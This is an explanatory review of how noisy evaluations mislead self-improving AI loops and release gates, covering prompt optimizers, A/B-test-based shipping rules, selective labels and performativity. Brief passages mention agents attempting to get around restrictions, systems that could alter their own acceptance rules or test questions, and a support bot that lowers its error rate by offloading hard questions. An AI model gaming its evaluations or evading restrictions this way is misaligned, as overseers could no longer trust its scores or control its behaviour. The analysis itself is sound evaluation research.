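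None of these rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayes rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% range from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. The significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one. In its eight runs with the smaller model, the test accepted only two changes, while greedy acceptance accepted 22. Neither change was harmful, but the test rejected most of the early rewrites that brought large gains.

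The stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested one decision at a time on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered real accuracy by about half a point, and the Bayes rule did 0.77 points better. The improvement came mainly from accepting fewer changes, since more than half of those it accepted were harmful. The benefit disappeared over whole runs, possibly because lock-in already acts as a threshold and a second one mostly blocks good changes, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

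### Gains shown by a prompt optimizer

The same problem appears in GEPA, a prompt optimizer that developers already use. GEPA uses a language model to analyze failures and write better instructions. It returns the version that scores highest on a set of validation questions, which it reuses throughout the search. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with newer Qwen models and checked the results on their held-out questions.

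On TREC with 16 validation questions, the validation score rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was only 1.2. When GEPA started from a program it had already improved, the validation score on TREC rose by another 25 points, but the real gain was 1.6.

With 256 validation questions, the measured gain on TREC was 15.9 points, slightly below the real gain of 18.9. The scores were much more accurate than in the 16-question search, but the instructions were no better. Hu and Tang had given each search the same number of scored answers, and the larger set used them up so quickly that GEPA found only three candidates. A larger validation set makes each choice more reliable but leaves fewer scored answers for trying new candidates, and on these tasks the two effects roughly cancelled.

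These findings show that someone who runs GEPA and quotes its validation score can be badly misled. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so the findings don't show that their published gains are inflated.

### Checking the result on 64 unused questions

A developer can check how much a loop has really gained by scoring the first and current versions on questions the loop never used. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 questions. Scoring both versions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score candidates.

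Across 151 such loops, the gain measured on the selection set was too high by 10.8 points on average, and its typical error was 15.5 points. The 64-question audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, which is still large compared with the average real gain of 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

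The audit also has to be large enough to give a better estimate than the loop's own. When the selection set had 256 questions, the loop's estimate had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for the 64-question audit. The audit was unbiased, but its extra noise made it less accurate overall.

Correcting the scores without new questions works less well. Hu and Tang shrank each accepted gain according to a reliability ratio calculated from the loop's records. This removed nearly all the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The method corrected too much on TREC, where the first gains were real, and too little on the other tasks. The records can show how much candidates differ from each other, but not how much luck on the reused questions has inflated the incumbent's score.

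### The case for stricter acceptance

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that the weak point of self-improving systems is how they decide which changes to accept, and proposes a stricter test based on betting. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and compares the candidate with the incumbent one question at a time, ignoring questions that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half its money that the candidate is right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units.

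If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount of money never rises above one unit. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter when the test stops, so the loop can accept a clearly better candidate early and save evaluations. The fastest possible acceptance takes eight wins in a row, since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26.

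ZayxShawn tried this on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts, scoring candidates on 40 reused problems and checking accepted changes on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it produced a large real gain. Greedy acceptance found that gain but also accepted other changes, and 30% to 42% of all the changes it accepted brought no improvement on the separate problems. PACE accepted only the one real improvement.

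In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. PACE made almost no changes.

The experiments tested the rules in different situations, which may be why these results seem to contradict Hu and Tang. A strict test does well when one change brings a very large gain or when no change helps. On TREC, gains often came from several moderate changes, which are harder to confirm with few questions. PACE showed the same weakness when ZayxShawn planted a less harmful instruction. Greedy acceptance gained 18 points there, even though 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful, while PACE gained 14.

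The two studies also tested different rules. Hu and Tang tried PACE's published test only on isolated decisions, not in their pre-registered runs, and it rarely accepted anything with 16 questions. ZayxShawn found that greedy acceptance made the weakest model worse by 4.9 points. Some of Hu and Tang's early runs also showed greedy acceptance making models worse, but their pre-registered runs did not.

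An accepted change that brings no improvement may do no harm. In the experiment without a large gain to find, every change that greedy acceptance made to the 3-billion-parameter model failed the check, yet the model's accuracy was the same at the end as at the start. ZayxShawn still counts constant unjustified changes as a drawback, which is reasonable for a product that other people depend on. A developer who can easily undo a bad change may prefer risking a few bad changes to missing an improvement.

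PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 200 useless candidates could accept up to ten of them on average. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing questions between generations, removes even the guarantee for each candidate. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the limit doesn't cover a whole run and relies on experiments with three to five seeds to show that the method works over a full run.

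### Audits of other self-improving systems

Noise can also look like progress when a model's weights change. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and ran every test on an untrained copy of the model as a control. With one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems, the untrained copy appeared to learn 6 problems and forget 9 between two tests. With 128 answers per problem, it appeared to learn none and forget one.

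Researchers sometimes count a problem as newly learned if the original model never solved it in many attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. By this standard, the untrained copy "learned" 7 of 25 hard competition problems, because one lucky answer was enough. Requiring two correct answers reduced the count to zero, but a single comparison with a control can also be lucky. When Xu and colleagues compared all 110 pairs of tests of the untrained model, the rate under the stricter standard was still 5.8%.

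The audit did detect real progress. Training on a stronger model's answers produced clear improvements on 8 to 11 of 22 problems that the original model almost never solved, while self-training did so on at most two.

It also found that a model can get worse at some problems while its average score rises. One method, STaR, trains a model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In one run it raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 of 1,163 problems, compared with about 8 for the untrained control. The researchers had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, so the rate of loss would probably be lower on ordinary ones. Even so, a loop that used only the average score would accept this change despite these losses.

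Other agents learn without changing their weights, by writing notes for themselves after each task. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two such methods on web-browsing tasks, running each experiment three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs than they did for an agent that kept no notes. Small differences early in a run lead to different notes, which affect every later task.

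The order of the tasks also mattered. When tasks came in the benchmark's usual order, roughly from easy to hard, agents using a method called ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without notes, but the gain was not statistically significant. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agents using ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than without notes.

In one example, an agent couldn't load a map website, so it estimated the distance between two places with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method in its notes and used it more and more often. These agents don't test a note before keeping it, so the cause differs from that in a keep-if-better loop, but both kinds of system can base later decisions on a result that was partly luck. Giving the agents clearer information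 about the tasks and the website closed only 31% of the gap that shuffling had caused.

### What experiments on instructions cannot show

In Hu and Tang's loops, only a short set of written instructions changes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a much wider range of changes. A system might alter what it can represent, how it searches, how information flows through it, how much computing power it has, or how it chooses among modifications.

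Better instructions also don't help the model write a better next proposal, because it uses the instructions only when it solves the task. The experiments therefore can't show whether self-improvement would speed itself up. A system that became better at proposing changes would raise μ, which would lower the acceptance threshold and make greedy acceptance safer. A system that could change its own acceptance rule or test questions might make its scores less trustworthy, but the mathematical model doesn't cover that case.

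When a stronger proposer, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote instructions for the 1.5-billion one, the real gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points. But after the first generation, only 9% of its candidates were better than the incumbent. The newer Qwen3.5-4B, working on its own instructions, made essentially all its gains with the first rewrite. Short instructions for a sorting task may have little room for improvement after that, so this early plateau is weak evidence about systems that can change more.

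Loops that edit an agent's *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, have more to change. *Evo-Bench* (2026) gave two models 24, 36 or 48 hours to improve a harness, and both the overall score and the validation score rose with each longer time limit. This suggests that loops with more to change can keep making progress for longer, although the evidence covers only two models and three time limits.

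*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examines whether such gains come from a better harness or from extra attempts at the same tasks. It compares editing the harness with other uses of the same computing budget, such as making more independent attempts or revising earlier ones. According to Hu and Tang's summary, edited harnesses do not consistently beat the alternatives. A harness can therefore produce a real rise in the number of tasks solved that does not carry over to new tasks.

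The winner's curse will affect any loop that chooses between versions using noisy scores, but Hu and Tang's figures for its size apply only to their models and tasks, which did not include agents or programming. They also make no claim about systems that improve their own ability to improve. Agents' results vary more from run to run, which would make the problem worse if the real gains stayed the same size. The same noise would matter less if a loop found much larger gains.

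## Release rules learned from past launches

A loop that keeps any higher-scoring change relies entirely on its evaluation. Companies with a product in public use have a second source of evidence, the *A/B test*. They give the new version to a random group of users, leave the others on the old one, and compare the results. An A/B test measures what the company cares about, but it takes time and exposes some users to changes that turn out to be bad. After enough launches, the company has a log of past changes, each with its gains on the evaluation and in the A/B test. If the two gains have been correlated, a good enough evaluation result might justify shipping the next change without an A/B test.

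Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, describes how to turn such a log into a release gate that ships a change, rejects it, or sends it to an A/B test. In the main example, a judge evaluates an AI support agent by marking whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The real outcome is whether the problem stays resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days.

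### Do gains on the evaluation predict real gains?

The gate works only if changes that gain more on the evaluation also tend to gain more in real use. This property is called *trial-level surrogacy*, a term from medicine, where a surrogate is a quick measurement that stands in for a slower and more important one, such as survival. "Trial-level" means each trial, or here each product change, is one data point.

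*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a surrogate can predict what happens to individual patients without showing how a treatment's effect on the surrogate will translate into an effect on survival, and that finding this out takes several randomised trials. For example, researchers once expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives after a heart attack, but in a trial with more than 1,700 patients, the drugs increased deaths.

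Teams usually validate an AI evaluation by checking that the judge agrees with human markers, but this doesn't show whether a higher score means more resolved problems. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 98% of replies, and two changes to a customer service agent each gain 3 points on the evaluation. The first makes replies correct more often by asking customers three extra questions first, and many customers give up. The second does so by looking up the order automatically. The judge is right about both gains, but only the second change resolves more problems. Better agreement with human markers wouldn't help the team tell the two changes apart.

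A benchmark that ranks very different models in the same order as users do may still not predict how users will respond to a small prompt edit, which could be the next change considered for release. The only direct evidence comes from comparable past changes for which both the benchmark gain and the gain for users were measured.

### Why a good evaluation can look useless in the log

Noise affects the gate twice. It makes the relationship the team learns from the log look weaker than it is, and then it adds error to the evaluation of the new change.

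Schultzberg's example assumes a true squared correlation of 0.6, which means that evaluation gains account for 60% of the variance in real gains. The evaluation has the reliability ratio of 0.8 worked out earlier, from true gains with a standard deviation of 2 points and noise of 1 point. True gains in the resolution rate are much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the A/B tests add noise of the same size, for a ratio of 0.5. The squared correlation in the log will be close to

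0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. If the errors in the evaluation and the A/B test are unrelated, they leave the covariance unchanged on average but increase both variances. The squared correlation is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6 for the true gains and 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 for the measured gains. Adding more launches to the log makes the estimate more precise, but it still approaches 0.24 rather than 0.6.

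The team can correct for this by subtracting the noise variances, which it knows roughly from the standard error of each evaluation and each A/B test. Here, 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, which brings the answer back to 0.6. Schultzberg tried this on simulated logs of 200 launches, with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measurements. The uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13, and the corrected one averaged 0.53. The corrected estimate still had a typical error of 0.17 in any single log, so its second decimal place is unreliable.

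Some mistakes in the correction are more dangerous than others. If the team understates its standard errors by 20%, it subtracts too little, and in Schultzberg's simulations a true squared correlation of 0.6 looks like 0.34. The gate then ships about 4% of changes instead of 15%, which wastes A/B tests but protects users. The estimate is too high instead when a team computes the evaluation from the same live conversations that the A/B test measures, because chance variation in those conversations moves both results together and looks like a real relationship. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the squared correlation looks like 0.98, and the gate ships more harmful changes than intended.

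A log can also mislead because many teams run an A/B test only after a change has passed some informal check on the evaluation, so the log contains only good evaluation scores. The spread of those scores can be smaller than the noise the team subtracts, and the calculation then breaks down. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a relationship with a true strength of 0.6 comes out as a perfect 1. The team can correct for this only if it knows the old screening rule.

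### The shipping threshold

When a new change arrives, the team has its noisy evaluation gain and wants to know how likely the real gain is to be zero or negative. In the support example, the average past change gained 0.5 points on the evaluation and 0.05 points in resolution rate, and the fitted line is

expected real gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured evaluation gain − 0.5)

The slope is the covariance, 0.465, divided by the variance of measured evaluation gains, 5. Real gains scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the risks are:

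| Measured evaluation gain | Expected real gain | Chance of no real gain |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 points | +0.14 points | 25% |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% |
| +4.0 | +0.38 | 4% |

A team that accepts a 10% risk would therefore ship any change that gains at least 2.94 points, reject any that loses at least 3.02 points, and test everything in between. Schultzberg calculates that the team would ship 14% of changes and reject 6% under this rule. The other 80% would still need an A/B test, even though the evaluation is a fairly good predictor.

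The idea of a shipping threshold also comes from medicine. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) defines the "surrogate threshold effect" as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the real outcome.

The threshold rises quickly as the evaluation of the new change gets noisier:

| Evaluation noise (standard error) | Shipping threshold | Changes shipped | Changes rejected |
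|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.36 points | 18% | 9% |
| 1 point | 2.94 | 14% | 6% |
| 2 points | 5.18 | 5% | 1% |

Noise raises the threshold because it flattens the line and widens the scatter around it. For the earlier pair of models that answered the same easy and hard questions once each, standard errors of 2, 1 and 0.5 points would require about 450, 1,800 and 7,200 questions. Going from 450 to 1,800 questions nearly triples the share of changes that can ship without a live test, but going to 7,200 adds only 4 percentage points. Even a noiseless evaluation would leave the threshold at about 2.2 points, because it would not explain 40% of the variance in real gains.

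The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Changes further above it carry less risk, so only about 5% of all shipped changes fail to bring a real gain. Schultzberg warns that this overall rate can rise toward 10% if teams keep revising a change and stop as soon as it clears the threshold, because most shipped changes will then be just above it. Reusing the same questions for every revision would increase the risk further, since the gate depends on the new score having no upward bias.

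### Short histories and mixed histories

So far, the team has known the true averages, variances and covariance. In practice it has to estimate them from its own log. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs of each of three lengths, fitted a gate to each with a 5% target, and calculated what share of the shipped changes would bring no real gain:

| Past launches in the log | Average share without a real gain | Logs that exceed the 5% target |
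|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The average error rates look acceptable, but a company has only one log and can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones. The worst gate in the simulations had an error rate of 16.8%. A team can protect itself by setting a stricter target than it needs, but it would then have to run more A/B tests. A team that runs one A/B test a week would already need about two years to collect a hundred launches, and the product could change a good deal in that time.

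These simulations drew their data from the same bell-curve model that the gate assumes, which is the most favourable case. Schultzberg also broke the assumptions one at a time, using a 10% target and 200 launches. Making extreme effects more common than a bell curve allows did little damage. A hidden mixture, in which one change in five came from a second group where the evaluation was a poor guide, did much more, and 26% of shipped changes brought no real gain. The estimated squared correlation was nearly right (0.34 against a true 0.33), so checking it would not have warned the team.

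Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation between the evaluation and the real outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose one kind of change loses 3 points on both, on average, and another gains 3 on both. Within each kind, the gain on the evaluation is unrelated to the gain on the outcome, and each has a variance of 1. In a log with equal numbers of each kind, the covariance is 9 and both variances are 10, so the squared correlation is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. A team with that log would trust the evaluation to choose between two changes of the same kind, even though it can't predict which will have the better outcome. Schultzberg therefore says that teams must define the kinds of change before looking at the relationship and never pool them. That is sound advice, but it worsens the shortage of data because each kind then needs its own long history.

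All of this depends on the next change resembling the past ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) similarly argue in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that historical data can disprove a language model's validity as a stand-in for human participants in A/B tests, but can't establish it for a truly new kind of change, where a substitute would be most useful.

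### The outcomes that stop arriving

Before the company adopts the gate, every change in the log has a real outcome. Afterwards, the company gets new outcomes only from the changes it A/B tests, which in the support example are those with evaluation gains between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It learns nothing about the changes that the gate ships directly, even though these reach all its users without a check.

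Suppose engineers start making changes that raise the judge's scores without helping customers, such as replies that sound more thorough. If this affects only changes with large evaluation gains, the A/B test results will look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that the share of harmful changes among those shipped could be anything from 0% to 100% without altering the data from the tested changes, so no analysis of that data could reveal the problem. The decision rule affects which evidence the company collects, not the quality of the changes, and the missing evidence is what would show the rule's mistakes.

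Researchers call this kind of gap the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The recorded outcomes are therefore not a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a much older version in medicine, known as verification bias, in which estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased when only some patients go on to have the definitive test.

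*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from small loans. If a loan officer approved an applicant the AI system would have refused, the repayment record shows which decision was right. If the officer refused someone the AI system would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. The lender can therefore check the AI system where it is stricter than the officers but not where it is more generous.

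The release gate is lopsided in the same way. With a threshold of 2.94 points, the company has A/B results for changes that gained between 2 and 2.94 points, so it can check whether lowering the threshold to 2 would be safe. It has no new results for changes that gained between 2.94 and 4 points because they shipped without a test, so it can't directly check whether it should raise the threshold to 4.

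The gate's decisions are easier to analyse than a judge's in one respect, because they depend only on the evaluation score, which the company has on file. Judges also respond to things that no data set records, such as a defendant's behaviour in the courtroom, so released and detained defendants may differ even when they look identical on paper. Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of this problem by using the fact that some judges release more people than others. If the straight-line model is right, the company can fit the line to the tested changes and extend it to the shipped ones, but it can't check whether the model is right for those.

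### What random audits restore and what they cost

Many statistical corrections for missing outcomes require every case to have some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that selective labels rarely meet this requirement, because experts always decide the clearest cases the same way. A company that controls its own gate can meet it by running A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested. In the support example, these audited changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. If the average gain is well below that, the gate isn't working as expected.

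The audited launches have to be a random sample. If the team picks the ones it feels unsure about, the results describe doubtful launches rather than typical ones.

Schultzberg simulated a gate handling 150 proposed changes per period, with a 10% limit on the risk. From the seventh period on, evaluation gains beyond 2 points lowered the real outcome instead of raising it. Without audits, the gate kept shipping about 19 changes per period, of which about 6 (31%) were harmful. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of the changes it was about to ship, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods. It then returned every change to A/B testing. Harmful launches per run, counted from the seventh period, fell from 59 to 23.

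Audits therefore limit the damage but do not prevent it. They also add back some of the A/B tests that the gate avoids. In the support example, the gate avoids about 29 tests in every 150 changes, and auditing 40% of the launches adds back about 8. Audits need not delay a launch, since the company can release the change to most users and keep a small random group on the old version for comparison. Because the groups are uneven in size, each audit needs more users in total than an ordinary test to be equally precise.

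A lower audit rate would be cheaper but slower to detect a problem, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate as an open question. The choice of rate matters less for a product whose changes rarely clear the threshold. Such a product would need a high audit rate to collect any evidence, but the gate would save little there anyway.

The company also doesn't learn whether rejected changes would have helped. Auditing them is harder to justify, because it means giving some users a version the company expects to be worse.

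### Tests on headlines and on a bank's support agents

Schultzberg applied the method to real data once, using headlines from Upworthy, a US media site. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* how the site showed visitors randomly chosen combinations of headline and image for the same article and counted clicks. In an *Author Correction* (2024), they reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled the random assignment in 7,004 of the experiments. Schultzberg took part of the archive, dropped the tests from the faulty period and those with too few viewers, and kept one comparison per test, which left 183 headline changes.

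For the evaluation, a language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliability ratios of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, but the corrected squared correlation between them was only 0.023. The fitted shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so the gate shipped nothing and sent every change to an A/B test.

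Shipping nothing was the right response to an evaluation with so little predictive value, and the test shows that precise scores can be irrelevant to the outcome. But the weak relationship between clarity ratings and clicks is not very surprising. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes how Upworthy made its name with headlines that withhold something to make people click, so clarity was an odd predictor of clicks. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and says that a better-matched rating might do better. The result is therefore weak evidence about evaluations of AI products. Because the gate shipped nothing, the test also could not check the gate's main promise, that few of the changes it ships will be harmful. So far, only one author's mathematics and simulations support that promise.

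Evidence from real AI agents is more encouraging, though less carefully analysed. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of ten variants of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a financial company. Customers gave higher satisfaction scores to variants that failed the evaluation less often. The two best variants cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points, while a variant that barely improved on the evaluation barely improved satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good evaluations reduce the need for expensive live experiments.

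Ten variants of one agent are a very short history by Schultzberg's standards. Gupta and colleagues give no figure for the correlation, and they used the evaluation to screen out unpromising variants before the live tests. The variants also differed greatly, since the baseline could only look up help articles and transfer customers to a person, while later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards. An evaluation that detects improvements of that size might still fail to show which of two similar prompts is better.

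Nubank's other results suggest that the relationship doesn't carry over from one product to another. Its debt management agent gained 40 points in customer satisfaction while its evaluation failures fell by 3.5 points. A line through the baseline and the best card-delivery variants would have predicted a gain of about 6 points. The two agents had different evaluations and starting points, so the results don't contradict each other, but a gate fitted to card deliveries would have been no use for debt management.

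### Rare and severe harms

A support agent either resolves a problem or doesn't, and a large company sees thousands of these outcomes a day. Serious harms are much rarer, which weakens the method in several ways.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a typical change raises or lowers that rate by 20%. An A/B test with 100,000 conversations in each group would produce about one incident per group. Measured in incidents per 100,000 conversations, the difference between the groups has a noise variance of 2, while the true effects of changes have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The reliability ratio is 0.04 / 2.04, or about 0.02. If the other numbers match the support example, a squared correlation of 0.6 would appear in the log as 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 0.01.

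Subtracting the noise doesn't help at this level, because in a log of 100 launches the measured variance would typically be off by about 0.3, several times the 0.04 the team is looking for. Raising the reliability ratio to two-thirds would take about 10 million conversations in each group for every launch.

Schultzberg's rule also limits how often a shipped change fails to help without limiting how much harm it does. A change that lowers the resolution rate by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that causes a disaster. That is tolerable when the losses are all small and reversible. For severe harms, a developer would have to weigh the size of each possible loss, as in the earlier comparison of false alarms and false clearances, and a 5% or 10% chance of a mistake would often be far too high.

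Developers of leading AI models also have fewer past launches to learn from. A company can make a hundred small changes to a support agent, but these developers release only a few models a year, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked. Random audits are also hard to defend, since they involve giving some users the change and seeing what happens. But if a developer holds back every model that crosses a fixed safety limit, it never learns which of those models would have been harmless, so its false alarms go unrecorded.

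Developers could fit the gate to a more common event that tends to precede the harm, such as an agent's attempts, successful or not, to get around a restriction. This would give them far more data, but the common event is itself a surrogate for the harm. A change might reduce clumsy attempts, which are easy to count, without reducing the rare successful ones. The developer would need evidence that past changes which reduced the attempts also reduced the harm, and they can't get it because the harm is too rare.

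## When acting on an estimate changes what it measures

A release gate can hide outcomes, but when the bank retrained its support bot, it changed the error rate it had measured on refund questions. Performativity is when acting on an estimate changes the quantity it estimates.

Machine-learning researchers have studied performativity mainly in models that predict what people will do. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. That paper lets the data depend on the model in use, whereas most prediction methods assume that data come from a fixed source. It writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with settings θ. For example, if a navigation app tells everyone leaving a concert that a side road is the fastest way home, the drivers fill the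 side road and the prediction becomes wrong.

Acting on a prediction can make it more or less likely to come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each effect. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

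The second model can look inaccurate on later data because acting on its predictions helped patients. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of returning for a group of patients, and the follow-up care cuts the risk to 20%. An analyst who refits the model to the new data will lower the prediction to 20%. If the hospital then decides these patients no longer need the care, their risk goes back to 30%.

### Stable and optimal predictions

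Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra cost makes some of them default. For one group of borrowers, the true default rate is 20% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank starts by predicting no defaults, 20% of the group default. The bank then refits its model and predicts 20%, so 30% default. The next rates are 35% and 37.5%, and they keep rising towards 40%.

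The process stops at 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. A prediction is *performatively stable* if refitting the model to the data that the prediction produces would leave the prediction unchanged.

A *performatively optimal* prediction has the lowest average error when each prediction is scored on the data it produces. Suppose the bank measures error by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Predicting 40% gives an average error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Predicting 0% gives 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.20, the lowest possible here, so 0% is optimal even though a fifth of the borrowers will default. The error is smaller because predicting 0% keeps interest low, so fewer borrowers default, and outcomes are easier to predict when defaults are rare. Refitting to those outcomes would immediately raise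 the bank's prediction to 20%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. The bank can check for stability by refitting the model once, but checking for optimality requires knowing how every other possible model would perform on the data it would produce. The stable model is close to the optimal one under certain conditions, but in general neither property implies the other.

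Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting will reach a stable point if

ε < γ/β

The three terms are:

- ε is the *sensitivity*, which measures how far the data move when the model changes. In the loan example, raising the prediction by 10 points raises the default rate by 5, so ε is 0.5.
- γ measures how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the bend, the less the best setting moves when the data change.
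- β limits how quickly the slope of the error curve can change when the data or the settings change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can push the model a long way.

Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the loan example, γ and β are both 2, so refitting converges if the sensitivity ε is below 1. Here ε is one half, so the distance falls from 40 points to 20, 10 and 5. If each extra point in the prediction caused 1.2 extra points of defaults, every refit would move further from the stable point.

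The theorem requires an error curve that bends upwards everywhere, and large neural networks generally don't have one. For these networks, the condition is a guide to what makes a loop unstable, but it isn't a guarantee.

### How performativity differs from Goodhart's law

Kehrenberg and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In one of their examples, a family buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. But performativity can occur without anyone manipulating a measure, as it does when drivers fill the side road just to get home.

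The bank's support bot illustrates the difference between performativity, Goodhart's law and adaptive reuse. If the engineers teach the bot to handle refunds better, the old error rate is out of date but the new one is correct, which is performativity without Goodhart's law. If the engineers' bonuses depend on the error rate, they might instead make the bot send every difficult refund question to a human. The error rate would then fall without the bot helping any more customers, which is an example of Goodhart's law. It is also performative, because the bot's behaviour has changed. In adaptive reuse, the engineers try hundreds of prompts on the same refund questions and keep the highest-scoring one, which may be no better at refunds than the old prompt.

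Testing on new refund questions would expose the inflated score from adaptive reuse, but it wouldn't catch the bot that avoids difficult questions, because that bot would avoid difficult new ones too. To detect this avoidance, the bank would have to measure something closer to its real goal, such as how many customers get the right refund without calling a human.

### What noise does inside the loop

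People who act on an estimate respond to its error as well as the true value, because they can't separate the two. For example, a hypothetical developer releases a new version of a chatbot every month. It gives the next version more safety training if the last measured rate of harmful replies was high, and less if it was low. Each version starts from the same base model, so earlier safety training doesn't carry over.

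If x is the current version's true failure rate and e is the measurement error, the next version's true rate is

x′ = a − b(x + e)

Here a is the next failure rate after a measurement of zero, and b is how many points the next rate falls for each extra point measured. Suppose a is 15% and b is 0.5. Without noise, the failure rate settles at a/(1 + b) = 10%. If one version has a rate of 14%, the next three have rates of 8%, 11% and 9.5%, so the distance from 10% halves each month.

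With b = 0.9 and a = 19%, the rate also settles at 10%, but the distance shrinks by only a tenth each month. With b above 1, the swings grow until something else limits them. The loop settles only if b is between −1 and 1. (A negative b describes a loop in which a high rate leads to another high rate, like the bank's loan defaults.)

Now suppose that the true rate is 10% but the test measures 13%. With b = 0.5, the developer overreacts, and the measurement error lowers the next version's true rate to 8.5%. Even if the test of that version is perfectly accurate, the version after it gets too little safety training and has a true rate of 10.75%.

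If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the next true rate is b² times the sum of the current true rate's variance and σ². In the long run, successive true rates have the same variance V, so V = b²(V + σ²), which gives

V = b²σ²/(1 − b²)

If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, σ² is 4. For b = 0.5, V is 0.25 × 4/0.75 = 1.33, so the true rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. For b = 0.9, V is about 17 and the standard deviation is 4.1 points, about twice that of the measurement noise that caused it.

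The developer can reduce these swings by responding to a steadier number than the latest measurement:

| What the developer responds to | Standard deviation of the true rate, b = 0.5 | Standard deviation of the true rate, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest measurement | 1.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Latest measurement, from four times as many questions | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Latest measurement, moved halfway towards 10% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
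| Average of the last two measurements | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Average of the last four measurements | 0.4 | 0.7 |

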